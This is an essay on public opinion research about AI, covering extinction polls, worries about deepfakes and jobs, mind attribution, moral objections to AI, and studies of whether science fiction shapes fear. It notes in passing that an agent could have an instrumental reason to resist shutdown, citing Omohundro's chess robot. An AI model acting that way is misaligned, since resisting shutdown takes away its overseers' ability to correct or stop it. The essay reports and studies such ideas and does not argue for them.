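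YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) surveyed 2,177 adults between 18 February and 1 March and found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A month later, 45% were concerned that AI would. Anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that a technology will, and people who worry about nuclear weapons should push the first figure higher still. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the broader question should have produced a clearly higher figure than the one about AI.

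The most likely explanation is that "AI" reminds people of a picture they already have of how the world might end, while "a technology" brings nothing particular to mind. That would fit the argument in *Skynet on the Brain* that people judge a danger partly by how easily they can imagine it. But the picture could come from the news rather than from fiction, and the polls can't separate the two.

Headlines tend to overstate the fear people report in surveys. Landymore's headline calls most Americans "terrified", based on a question about the size of a risk. When YouGov asked in the spring how people felt about advances in AI, and let them choose as many words as they liked, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". Fear may have grown by September, but "cautious" probably still describes the typical American better than "terrified".

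### Extinction compared with other worries

In the same spring survey, YouGov asked about fifteen other things that AI might lead to, showing each respondent ten of them at random. The share who were very concerned was highest for misleading deepfakes (fabricated video and audio), at 63%. It was 57% for a decline of human oversight in decision-making, 56% for political propaganda and 54% for the erosion of privacy. Half were very concerned that AI would diminish human creativity and drive, and 45% that it would replace human jobs. The share was lowest for the reinforcement of society's biases, at 37%, about twice the 18% who were very concerned about the end of the human race.

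Adding the people who were somewhat concerned doesn't change the order much. About 80% had some concern about deepfakes, privacy or human oversight, and about three quarters about jobs. Each of the fifteen items concerned many more people than extinction did.

People do worry about losing control of AI. Human oversight came second on the list, and in AP-NORC's poll human control was as important to people as protecting workers. But a machine can take control, as Skynet does, or people can hand it over because the machine is cheaper or quicker. "A decline of human oversight in decision-making" sounds much more like people handing it over, as when a bank chooses to let software decide who gets a loan.

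Job loss ranks lower on YouGov's list than it does in many conversations about AI, partly because people fear for other workers more than for themselves. In the spring survey, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in America, but only 36% of employed people were at least somewhat concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. Jain's point about theoretical dangers therefore applies to unemployment too, though less strongly, because a worker can see the software that might replace her.

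### Changes since 2022

General unease about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed high since. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. The share then barely changed, and it was 52% again in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults.

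Concern rose on a different timeline among younger adults. Among people under 30, it went from 29% in 2022 to 42% in 2023 and kept climbing, reaching 55% in 2026. They are now about as worried as people over 65, who have had decades longer to see films about dangerous computers.

Fear of extinction has followed a different course from general unease, falling between April 2023 and the end of 2024 and then returning almost to its starting level. YouGov's series has no figure for 2022, so we can't tell whether this fear jumped along with general unease. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. That November, YouGov (2023) found 43% in a sample of 1,989. MarketingProfs reports that the figure was down to 36% at the end of 2024. YouGov recorded a rise during 2025, and the figure was 45% in spring 2026.

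Over roughly the same period, the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in the summer of 2023 and 48% in February 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). This greater awareness didn't produce a lasting increase in the fear of extinction, at least up to that spring. Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to remove the fear either. In the survey from late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of everyone, although people aren't always good judges of their own knowledge.

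Among worries about AI, worry about jobs has grown most clearly since 2023. Pew found that the share of adults who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. On a similar question, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found an increase from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

AI's rank among feared causes of human extinction has changed less than the public debate might suggest. When YouGov followed up its first question in April 2023, at least four other possible causes worried more people than AI did. Four causes also ranked above AI in August 2025, though the questions were different. In Britain, however, the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival jumped by ten points in 2023, after YouGov had tracked opinion there for six years (YouGov, 2023).

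American liberals are now more likely than conservatives to worry that AI will end humanity, which wasn't the case in 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar gap between parties, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

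The September figures also help to explain Quinnipiac's 73%. Even among liberals, who had become much more worried, concern on YouGov's question was 12 points lower than Quinnipiac found among all adults that month. Rising alarm alone is therefore unlikely to account for the difference, and Quinnipiac's milder phrase, "could potentially threaten", probably explains much of it.

### How closely the fears match the films

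None of these questions about extinction specifies how or why AI would kill everyone. A person who answers "very concerned" may be imagining Skynet, a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, or a system that destroys people by accident. The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll therefore doesn't measure how many people believe in the rogue machine story.

Quinnipiac came closer to measuring that belief with another question, which asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. More people chose human misuse (52%) than autonomous agents (33%), although films about rogue AI seldom make the person directing the AI the villain. People who chose misuse may also fear rogue machines, so the share who do could be well above a third. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their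 own to harm people.

Public distrust of military AI is closer to what the films depict. *Colossus* and the *Terminator* series both begin with a government putting a computer in charge of its defences. In YouGov's spring survey, only 3% of Americans trusted the military's AI systems more than its leaders to make decisions about deadly force, while 53% trusted the leaders more. Viewers of these films would be expected to hold that opinion, though people can also form it without seeing a film.

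The highest-ranked worries have much less to do with killer machines. Deepfakes, propaganda and the loss of privacy all involve people or companies using AI against other people. The fear of losing jobs and skills has a precedent in the play *R.U.R.*, where robots make human workers unnecessary before any robots revolt, but it has no real counterpart in *The Terminator*, the film that came to Theusch's mind.

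Another common worry is that AI will do harm by accident. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 69.5% of Americans expect the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% expect valuable ones. The worry about harm fits Wiener's bottle factory better than Skynet, though harmful unintended outcomes could include almost anything that goes wrong.

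Stories about robots who deserve sympathy seem to have affected public worries even less. When Clearer Thinking compared sixteen concerns about AI among people in the United States, the suffering of AI systems came last by a clear margin.

YouGov's list of causes of extinction provides a rough check on how much films alone can influence what people expect. Films have shown zombie apocalypses and alien invasions at least as often as machine revolts, but only 3% of respondents chose zombies and 2% chose aliens, and some of those answers were probably jokes. Robots and AI got 16%, though the word "robots" tends to make people think of films. Repeated exposure to a fictional disaster is evidently not enough to make many people expect it. Unlike zombies, however, AI exists, and films may influence beliefs about a real technology more than beliefs about an imaginary monster.

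Films also can't easily explain the recent changes. Liberals and conservatives have both had forty years to watch *The Terminator*, yet between 2023 and 2026 concern about extinction rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one point among conservatives. Films may help explain why so many people in both groups were already worried in 2023, but something else must have caused the groups to diverge after that.

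## What people think AI wants, and why some find it morally wrong

Polls on extinction don't show whether people who fear AI think it wants anything. Psychologists study this under the name "mind attribution", which means crediting a machine with feelings, intentions, desires or free will.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two dimensions of mind: agency, which includes planning and self-control, and experience, which includes feelings such as pain and pleasure. People can credit a machine with one and not the other. For example, Skynet needs agency to start a nuclear war, but it doesn't need to feel pain.

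People see minds in things on very little evidence. In a classic experiment, people who watched an animation of moving triangles and circles described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. One explanation is that mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal, so evolution favoured people who saw agents too readily. Chatbots give people much more reason to see a mind than moving shapes do, because until recently only people could hold a long and varied conversation. Freire and colleagues think that decades of science fiction reinforce the habit, but the causes they describe are far older than film, so people might see motives in a talking machine even if nobody had ever made a film about one.

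### What the public and AI researchers expect

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Both groups answered the same questions about "subjective experience", which the survey defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including seeing, hearing, and feeling pleasure and pain. The table gives the median answers.

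| Chance that an AI system with subjective experience | US adults | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Existed in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Will exist by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Will exist by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Will never exist | 25% | 10% |

The two groups' estimates were surprisingly close, but people within each group disagreed a lot. For 2024, the public's mean estimate was 16%, more than three times the median, so a minority must have thought it fairly likely that some AI could already feel. For 2100, the standard deviation was about 35 percentage points in both groups, a wide spread on a scale of 0 to 100.

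The forecasts also depended on how Dreksler and colleagues asked the question. Some respondents named the year by which the chance would reach a given level, and the public's median year for a 90% chance was 2075. But people asked directly about 2100 gave a median of only 60%. The question about years had no "never" option, so doubters may have given earlier dates than they believed in. Only about 6% of the invited researchers took part, and AI systems have become far more capable since 2024, so these numbers are a rough guide to opinion at that time.

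Among the public, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14% disagreed. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Most Americans therefore associate subjective experience in AI with danger, as in films where the trouble starts when a machine becomes self-aware. The argument about the off switch doesn't link danger to subjective experience.

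The survey doesn't show why people make the connection. Some may think that a machine with feelings could resent its makers or fear dying. Others may assume that only a very advanced system could feel, and that very advanced systems are dangerous anyway. Neither group reached a consensus on whether such a machine would behave more morally towards people. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe a similar assumption, that a more intelligent system would also be more moral, and point out that this doesn't follow.

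These forecasts cover emotions only as feelings, and they don't cover motivation or free will. A machine could have feelings without ambitions, or the reverse. Dreksler and colleagues call for more research on how people perceive agency, autonomy and self-awareness in AI. They found that few people were confident that the AI of 2024 had feelings, but their results don't show how many thought it wanted anything.

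More of the public (41%) than of the researchers (17%) agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience. Large majorities of both groups (85% of the public and 68% of researchers) wanted developers to start implementing safeguards now. Dreksler and colleagues say they can't tell whether people wanted to protect humans or the AI systems.

### Whether wording creates the fear

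Journalists and companies often write that AI "thinks", "decides" or "hallucinates". Critics worry that this anthropomorphic language, which attributes human traits to machines, gives readers false beliefs about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 people in the United States.

Most participants read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either language models or recommendation systems, which pick films and products for people. The researchers had edited each set of excerpts into two versions with the same content but different wording. In a passage on language models, for example, nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" in one version and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. Another 97 participants read a "Doomsday" packet of unedited excerpts about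 catastrophic risks from AI.

Everyone answered questions before and after reading. To measure beliefs about loss of control, Hou and colleagues asked how much people agreed, for example, that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. They also asked who was to blame for harm involving AI, whether AI would match or replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

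The results are Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if anthropomorphic wording had an effect with how likely they are if it had none. When data for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control. It was inconclusive on whether AI would become as good as human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence on loss of control was also inconclusive.

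The Doomsday packet did change some opinions. People viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively (Bayes factor of more than 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37). Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the packet, which could explain part of the shift in confidence.

Even the Doomsday packet didn't clearly change beliefs about losing control, the outcome closest to the rogue machine story. Perhaps such beliefs are hard to shift in a session that took 38 minutes on average, or perhaps 97 people were too few. The experiment never showed that its measure of loss of control could detect a change. The lack of an effect from anthropomorphic wording is therefore less informative for this outcome than for safety testing and AI's effect on society, where the Doomsday packet clearly changed opinions.

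The sample passages also describe AI as thinking and deciding, but not as wanting anything. A text about an AI that wants to survive would be a stronger test. Hou and colleagues note that years of exposure to anthropomorphic language might still have an effect.

One result suggests that the influence could run the other way, with fear of AI encouraging people to see it as humanlike. Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and those given the Doomsday packet used more anthropomorphic language after reading it than before. Hou and colleagues call the evidence strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and elsewhere they call 2.9 weak.

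### Tool, mind or moral problem

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from up to mid-2024 and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, mostly from before mid-2023. They also conducted 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found three recurring debates: whether developers should program AI with rules or let it learn from data (method), whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker (mind), and what is morally right, especially whether to slow AI down or speed it up (morality).

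The researchers used software to group words that appear in similar contexts. In the newspapers, one group consisted almost entirely of forms of "dystopian" and "science fiction". On Twitter, the group they labelled "existential risk" included "take over", "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out". So people often discuss the danger as something a machine does, though a phrase like "take over" doesn't show whether the writer thinks the machine wants to.

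The professionals disagreed about what AI is. Sergio thought that calling it a coworker was mostly a marketing ploy, and that "it's still a tool". Raymond was willing to call a chatbot "an early proto-entity". Diana, a manager, loved talking to one, but it also scared her. Because these people work with AI, their interviews are better evidence of the range of possible views than of what the public commonly thinks.

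Raymond's fear depended on the machine having a mind. He mocked plans to build something cleverer and more powerful than people and then enslave it, given how slavery has gone in the past. This is the plot of *R.U.R.*, which makes sense only if the machine can object to being enslaved. Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI company, thought that even very advanced systems probably have no overarching goal and compared them to a cacophony of "10 million different personalities".

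*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports Ryan's side with a version of the projection argument. It argues that language models have no equivalent of biological drives or feelings, so they have no intrinsic reason to dominate or exterminate people. If that is correct, Raymond has no motive to rebel. But an agent can have an instrumental reason to resist shutdown without an intrinsic one, as Omohundro's chess robot does. The paper also recommends guardrails against blackmail and other abuses and notes that people may get around them, so it doesn't assume that a machine without drives is safe.

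Raymond also wanted a machine smart enough to answer, "No, I'm not doing that," if someone tried to misuse it. A pure tool does whatever its owner asks, so a malicious owner could use it to do enormous damage. In most films a machine that refuses orders is the danger, but someone who mainly fears other people could see it as a protection.

### Objections to a machine with no desires

Some people see AI as a moral threat, whether or not they also think it dangerous. An experiment by Schenk, Müller and Keiser suggests that this disapproval has little to do with a machine's supposed motives. They asked 578 people how morally acceptable it was for an AI, a computer program or a human to perform a task such as diagnosing cancer. People found AI less acceptable than a human, and describing the machine in human terms made no difference. They also judged AI and a "computer program" alike, though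 presumably few people think an ordinary computer program wants anything.

The objection about responsibility may be stronger if the machine lacks a mind. If software wrongly refuses someone a loan, blaming the software is pointless, and everyone who helped build or use it can blame someone else. Simon, a salesperson whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed, said that people keep building on one another's work, so no one is fully accountable. Paul, another interviewee, had sat on an AI ethics committee that broke up without agreeing on any standard. Its members were frustrated that they couldn't make AI into a moral agent, while Paul thought whoever gave the order was guilty. Most of the people whom Dreksler and colleagues surveyed thought that an AI with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions, so this objection might trouble them less if the machine had a mind.

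People who object to AI's effect on work are usually objecting to what employers do. *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, an article in *New Labor Forum*, argues that AI is degrading human work rather than abolishing it. In this account, employers have long used machines, or just the idea of them, to turn good jobs into bad ones, and to hide the people who still do the work so that those people can be paid less. A story in which AI acts by itself would help those employers, because it would draw attention away from the hidden workers.

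Deepak, an Indian data scientist in the interviews, compared AI companies to the British firms that bought cheap Indian cotton, processed it in Britain and sold the cloth back to India, ruining the local textile industry. He feared that a few companies or countries could now manipulate people as well as economies. Ambitious companies could do this even if their AI obeyed them perfectly.

Religious objections tend to concern what people might become. Pope Leo XIV (2026) writes in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching), that technology is not "inherently evil" but is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of the people who devise, fund, regulate and use it. He doesn't go as far as Nana in *R.U.R.*, who thought that all such inventions offended God. The Dialog's *Pope Leo’s AI encyclical — Magnifica Humanitas — warns of dehumanization*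 (2026) reports that he compares the attempt to build an AI future without God to the Tower of Babel, so the offence is the builders' pride.

Pope Leo XIV warns that AI could increase inequality, weaken democracy and damage what it means to be human, according to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026). The religious basis for the last concern is the belief that people are always more than what they achieve, what records show about them or what a machine could imitate. He sets out this belief in a passage that appears in *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), from the American bishops' conference (USCCB). On this view, treating a person as a set of data insults human dignity even if the data are accurate and the software works well.

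### Objections that benefits can't outweigh

A principled objection to AI should remain even if AI improves. Simon Friis and James Riley, researchers at Harvard Business School, used this idea to separate moral objections from practical ones. They asked 2,357 American adults about a total of 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. People judged each occupation on their list twice, first with AI as it was at the time and then with AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a human.

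Public support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. That removed about two fifths of the resistance, since the share of occupations without support fell from 70% to 42%. Friis and Riley take this as a sign that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is. A small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off limits however well the AI performed. Even so, 94–96% of respondents accepted AI as an aid to human work, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*

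The study's abstract, reproduced in the economics blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), reports 23,570 ratings. That is about 25 per occupation, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any particular job.

The protected jobs mostly involve caring for people, and the objection may again be that AI has no mind. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist. Someone who believes this could reject a robot therapist because it cannot care about the patient, however good its advice. Deepak's rule for himself was to have humanlike conversations only with humans.

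*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most participants didn't oppose using AI, but most of those who did said their views would stay the same even if it proved beneficial. In separate results for four uses of AI, most opponents disregarded both risks and benefits for three of them: AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI.

In a later version of the paper, with four studies, outright opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use. If just over half of those opponents are absolutists, absolutists could make up as little as 3% of the public for one use and more than a fifth for another. Moral opposition also seems to affect behavior. In a grading task where AI would have benefited participants, a one-standard-deviation increase in moral opposition was associated with a 42% fall in the use of AI.

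The two lines of research are compatible because Friis and Riley counted occupations, while the other researchers counted opponents. Much of the resistance to AI at work can be practical even if the people who reject AI art or companions do so on principle. The survey questions also differed. A cheaper and more accurate AI data entry clerk is easier to imagine than an AI companion that has turned out to be good for people, and a respondent who doesn't believe a companion could be good for people may just repeat an earlier answer.

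The researchers also found that one general attitude explained people's opinions of AI better than separate concerns about each use. They take this as evidence that people have moral intuitions first and find reasons afterwards. But people with a consistent principle, such as that machines should never replace human judgement or affection, would show the same pattern. Refusing to count benefits isn't a sign of poor reasoning either, since most people would oppose slavery however much it raised output. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moralization works.

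A committed minority may still have a lot of influence. The forum post *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* predicts a backlash based on human moral psychology, and its discussion includes the suggestion that a few million influential and committed people would be enough to slow AI down. They could do so for moral reasons without believing that AI will ever disobey anyone.

### Threats to human identity

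AI art upsets people partly because many regard art as something only humans can make. Psychologists distinguish realistic threats (to safety, jobs and resources) from symbolic or identity threats (to a group's values and sense of who it is). Skynet is a realistic threat, whereas a program that writes a good poem endangers nobody's life but may pose a symbolic threat by making a poet feel less special.

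Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026), in *When the Source Is Artificial*, tested reactions of this kind by showing 138 participants a short video from an AI or a human source, with or without errors. The AI source produced more negative emotions. The errors made no clear difference, though they should have made reactions worse if people disliked AI videos because the technology is unreliable, and might have reassured people if they felt outclassed.

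Gabbiadini and colleagues then examined what connected these emotions with being less willing to use AI. The only reliable link was intergroup anxiety, the nervousness people feel about dealing with members of another group, who might judge or look down on them. Identity threat and realistic threat were not reliable links, but the study had only about 35 people in each of its four conditions and could easily have missed a modest effect. It also measured all these reactions at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Still, intergroup anxiety involves treating AI as a kind of social being, one that seems able to judge people but need not want to rule them.

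One moral objection, that people might mistreat AI, does depend on the machine having an inner life. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* rejects this objection on the ground that AI cannot suffer. Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and the public to suppose that an AI did have subjective experience, and both groups were divided on whether to protect its welfare for its own sake. Support for protecting such systems was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to that for protecting businesses.

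## Whether fiction changes what people believe about AI

University of Delaware researchers surveyed about 1,900 American adults in March 2020. The university reported that 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who don't watch the genre. Frequent viewers were also more likely to think that AI would do society more good than harm. These results are the opposite of what one would expect if films taught people to fear AI.

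### Two explanations for the gap

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to a kind of media gradually shifts beliefs about the real world. In the older version, which covers television as a whole, people who watch for many hours a day absorb the picture of the world that most programmes share. A later version covers particular genres, such as science fiction.

Under either version, which way beliefs move depends on how AI is portrayed on screen. Heavy viewers should become more fearful if most fictional AIs are menacing, and come to like AI if most are helpful. Most of the robot servants that Saffari and colleagues tagged stayed loyal, so the Delaware result doesn't refute cultivation, but only counts against the idea that science fiction cultivates fear.

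The rival explanation is selection. People who already like technology choose to watch science fiction, and they would like AI just as much if they had never seen a robot film. Another result from the same survey fits this explanation. Among people who used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, 63% supported developing AI, compared with 51% of everyone else, which is also a 12-point gap. Using a voice assistant has little in common with watching *The Matrix*, except that both probably attract people who enjoy technology.

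In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) used the survey to score each person's support for AI from 0 to 4, based on questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. They then compared people who were similar in age, education, income, politics, religion, reliance on technology and deference to scientists. The remaining difference between people who watched science fiction nearly every day and people who hardly ever did was about 0.12 points, which could be chance.

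The gap seems to mostly disappear once the comparison controls for what kind of people watch science fiction, as the selection account predicts. However, this method can underestimate fiction's effect. If years of *Star Trek* taught someone to trust scientists, comparing her only with people who trust scientists equally would hide part of the programme's effect.

Selection and cultivation make different predictions about change over time, so Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. Heavy viewers' support for AI had not clearly risen or fallen relative to other people's. Allowing for sampling error, the change among the heaviest viewers relative to the lightest could be anything from a fall of about 0.1 points to a rise of about 0.2, so a large loss of support is unlikely. Total hours of television made no clear difference either.

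That is a weak test of a theory about gradual change, because the average respondent was already 49 at the first interview. If robot films influenced what people that age believe about AI, they had probably done so long before March 2020.

Science fiction did matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicts a score of 2.89 at the second interview for regular science fiction viewers and 2.30 for non-viewers. But among science fiction fans, it predicts 1.77 for those who regularly talked about technology with friends, family or co-workers and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly positive about AI, made fiction's friendly robots seem more believable, while conversations may have dwelt on the menacing ones because they make better stories. This is a guess, since nobody recorded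 the conversations. The combinations explained less than 1% of the variation in people's attitudes, and the researchers warn against making too much of them.

They also asked people for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Of the 1,936 people in the first round, 11% mentioned fiction and 13% mentioned a danger, but only 1% did both. The *Terminator* films or Skynet were named by 35 people, and 56 mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. People who followed technology news were more likely than others to mention a danger, but frequent science fiction viewers were not. Many answers were a word or two long, so someone who typed "Terminator" may well have had a danger in mind. Still, people who mentioned fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else.

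### People who find the films realistic

A film might influence only the viewers who believe it. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) examines this using a survey of 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020. Respondents could tick as many items as they liked from a list of things AI might be able to do. About 19% ticked "take over the world", while 51% ticked "replace human jobs".

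People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. The comparison is crude because most people named more than one source, and few people can say where they picked up an idea.

Nader and colleagues reported a link between thinking entertainment depicts AI realistically and believing AI could take over the world. Of the 455 people who thought the depictions were realistic, 108 (24%) held that belief, compared with 33 (19%) of the 175 who disagreed. The odds of holding the belief were about 1.3 times as high in the first group.

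The link was reported as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.005, but a five-point difference between groups of this size could easily be chance. The p-value may come from a test that also included people who neither agreed nor disagreed that the portrayals were realistic. Even a real link wouldn't show that films caused the belief, because anyone who already expects an AI takeover has a reason to call *The Terminator* realistic.

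In other ways, people who found AI on screen realistic were more relaxed about it. Excluding those with no clear view, 83% of them were optimistic about AI's future, compared with 64% of people who found the portrayals unrealistic. They were also less likely to think that AI could take jobs (54% against 69%), and far more likely to imagine having an affectionate relationship with an AI (42% against 15%). If films persuade people who take them seriously, they seem to persuade them that romance with an AI is possible at least as much as that AI could revolt.

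Before the survey, Nader and colleagues showed clips from *Terminator 2* and other films to focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas. Only one participant thought a doomsday was realistic, and they didn't expect it to resemble the films. They described a larger-scale version of Wiener's bottle factory, in which an AI "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" would burn the world by accident while trying to optimise some product.

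### Knowing the plot without seeing the film

Comparing heavy and light viewers can show fiction's effect only if light viewers don't know the story. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Envisioning AI futures*. They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, none of them studying science or engineering. Only 15 liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without being asked. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another had learned about machine takeovers from other people and from jokes on the internet.

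If nearly everybody knows the plot secondhand, a survey can detect only the effect of extra viewing. Films could have made a whole country more afraid of AI without creating any difference between its heavy and light viewers. The null results from Brewer and Nader are therefore evidence against an effect of watching more science fiction, but they provide little evidence about the effect of living in a culture full of it.

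Vicsek and Pinter also separated what people can imagine from what they expect. They asked students to describe a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the students thought would happen.

Students easily imagined bad futures, including uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. About a third of them used a film as shorthand, and one simply answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories. They think the gap matters politically because people who cannot describe a future they want will find it hard to work towards one.

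Few students expected the bad futures shown in films to happen as depicted. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. Most of the others thought it exaggerated something true, and they tended to think the extreme versions were 100 to 200 years away. A few found the films so negative that they came to think better of AI.

Some people who tell pollsters they are concerned that AI will end the human race may, like these students, easily picture the robots without thinking they are likely to come.

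It is less clear that films created the imagination gap. All but eight students said science fiction had influenced them, and seven of those eight mentioned it anyway. But students may mention a film like *The Matrix* just because it is the quickest way to describe a fear they got elsewhere. One student pointed out that a bad future has more potential for drama than one in which everybody is satisfied, which would be true even if nobody had ever filmed either. Vicsek and Pinter had no comparison group that had grown up without these stories, and such a group would probably be hard to find.

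The students relied on films less in the second round of interviews, after ChatGPT appeared. Many had used chatbots like it by then, and they talked more about misinformation and jobs. A few instead thought the films might not be so far-fetched, given how well a chatbot could already talk. Each round had only 30 people, so the change is suggestive at best.

### Countries with friendlier robots

Researchers can get around the problem of shared stories by comparing countries that tell different ones, such as Japan and the United States. Japan's most famous robot, Astro Boy, helps people and fights for peace. If popular stories determine how a country feels about AI, the Japanese should fear it less than Americans do.

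In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States through YouGov between December 2022 and January 2023. They described four kinds of story about AI and war, and asked which had influenced people most. In one, AI provides smarter weapons that attack enemies and protect their makers. In another, a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators. The other two are about what it means to be human and about machines as friends or guardians.

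The story about smarter weapons had the most influence in all four countries. The uprising story came second everywhere except Japan, where it had little influence. In Japan, 34% of respondents said that none of the four stories had influenced them, compared with 9% in India.

Yet when Bode and colleagues asked whether the four stories left anything out, most of the Japanese respondents who gave an opinion of weaponised AI were critical, and only one was favourable. Bode and colleagues also cite Ipsos polls in which Japanese opposition to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves, rose from 48% in 2018 to 59% in 2020, when American opposition was 55%.

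Many Indian respondents named films that echo the uprising plot, such as *Enthiran* (also released as *Robot*), its sequel *2.0* and *Ra.One*. But Indians were the most favourable of the four groups towards AI, and in the 2020 Ipsos poll India was the only country where a majority supported autonomous weapons. Support for armed AI was therefore higher in India, which has popular uprising films of its own, than in the country where the uprising story had least influence.

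This finding counts against the idea that stories determine the fear, but it is far from decisive. The questions were about weapons, and several Japanese respondents objected to war itself, with or without AI. People can be fond of robots in homes and hospitals and still not want them armed. The Indian respondents answered in English, which leaves out most of the country. Countries also differ in their armies, neighbours and economies, so comparing four of them can't isolate the effect of films.

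There is less evidence on civilian AI. Bode and colleagues mention a 2023 survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa tended to trust it more than people elsewhere did. India was again among the more trusting countries, despite its films.

The survey also shows that self-reported influence is weak evidence. When Bode and colleagues asked whether popular culture had influenced people's thinking on regulating armed AI, 57% of Indians and 51% of Americans said yes. When asked to explain how, 50% of Indians and 42% of Americans said they didn't know. Some respondents may have been influenced without being able to describe it, and others may have said yes because the preceding questions were all about stories.

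Many respondents, especially Americans, volunteered a fear that bad people would use AI for bad purposes, which none of the four stories covered. Bode and colleagues conclude that the Terminator image might be less influential than people assume.

### Experiments with labels and pictures

Surveys can't rule out that attitudes to AI determine which films people watch and believe. Experiments can, by deciding at random who sees what.

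Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and critics accuse them of scaring the public with science fiction. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested whether such wording changes opinion in a survey of 1,000 Americans and reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. One question asked about either "lethal robots" or "robotic weapons", with half the respondents seeing each term, and a second used either "killer robots" or "autonomous weapons". The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly.

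With 500 people in each group, Carpenter could have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points, but would probably have detected a larger one, which the critics seem to have in mind.

Carpenter and Kevin Young extended this work in a 2018 paper, which they summarised for Good Authority, a political science site for general readers. They asked 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they would have killer robots in mind, and half answered afterwards. Again the label made no difference, and neither did the question order across the whole sample. Young and Carpenter describe the earlier label result as an exploratory analysis, so the two findings are probably not independent.

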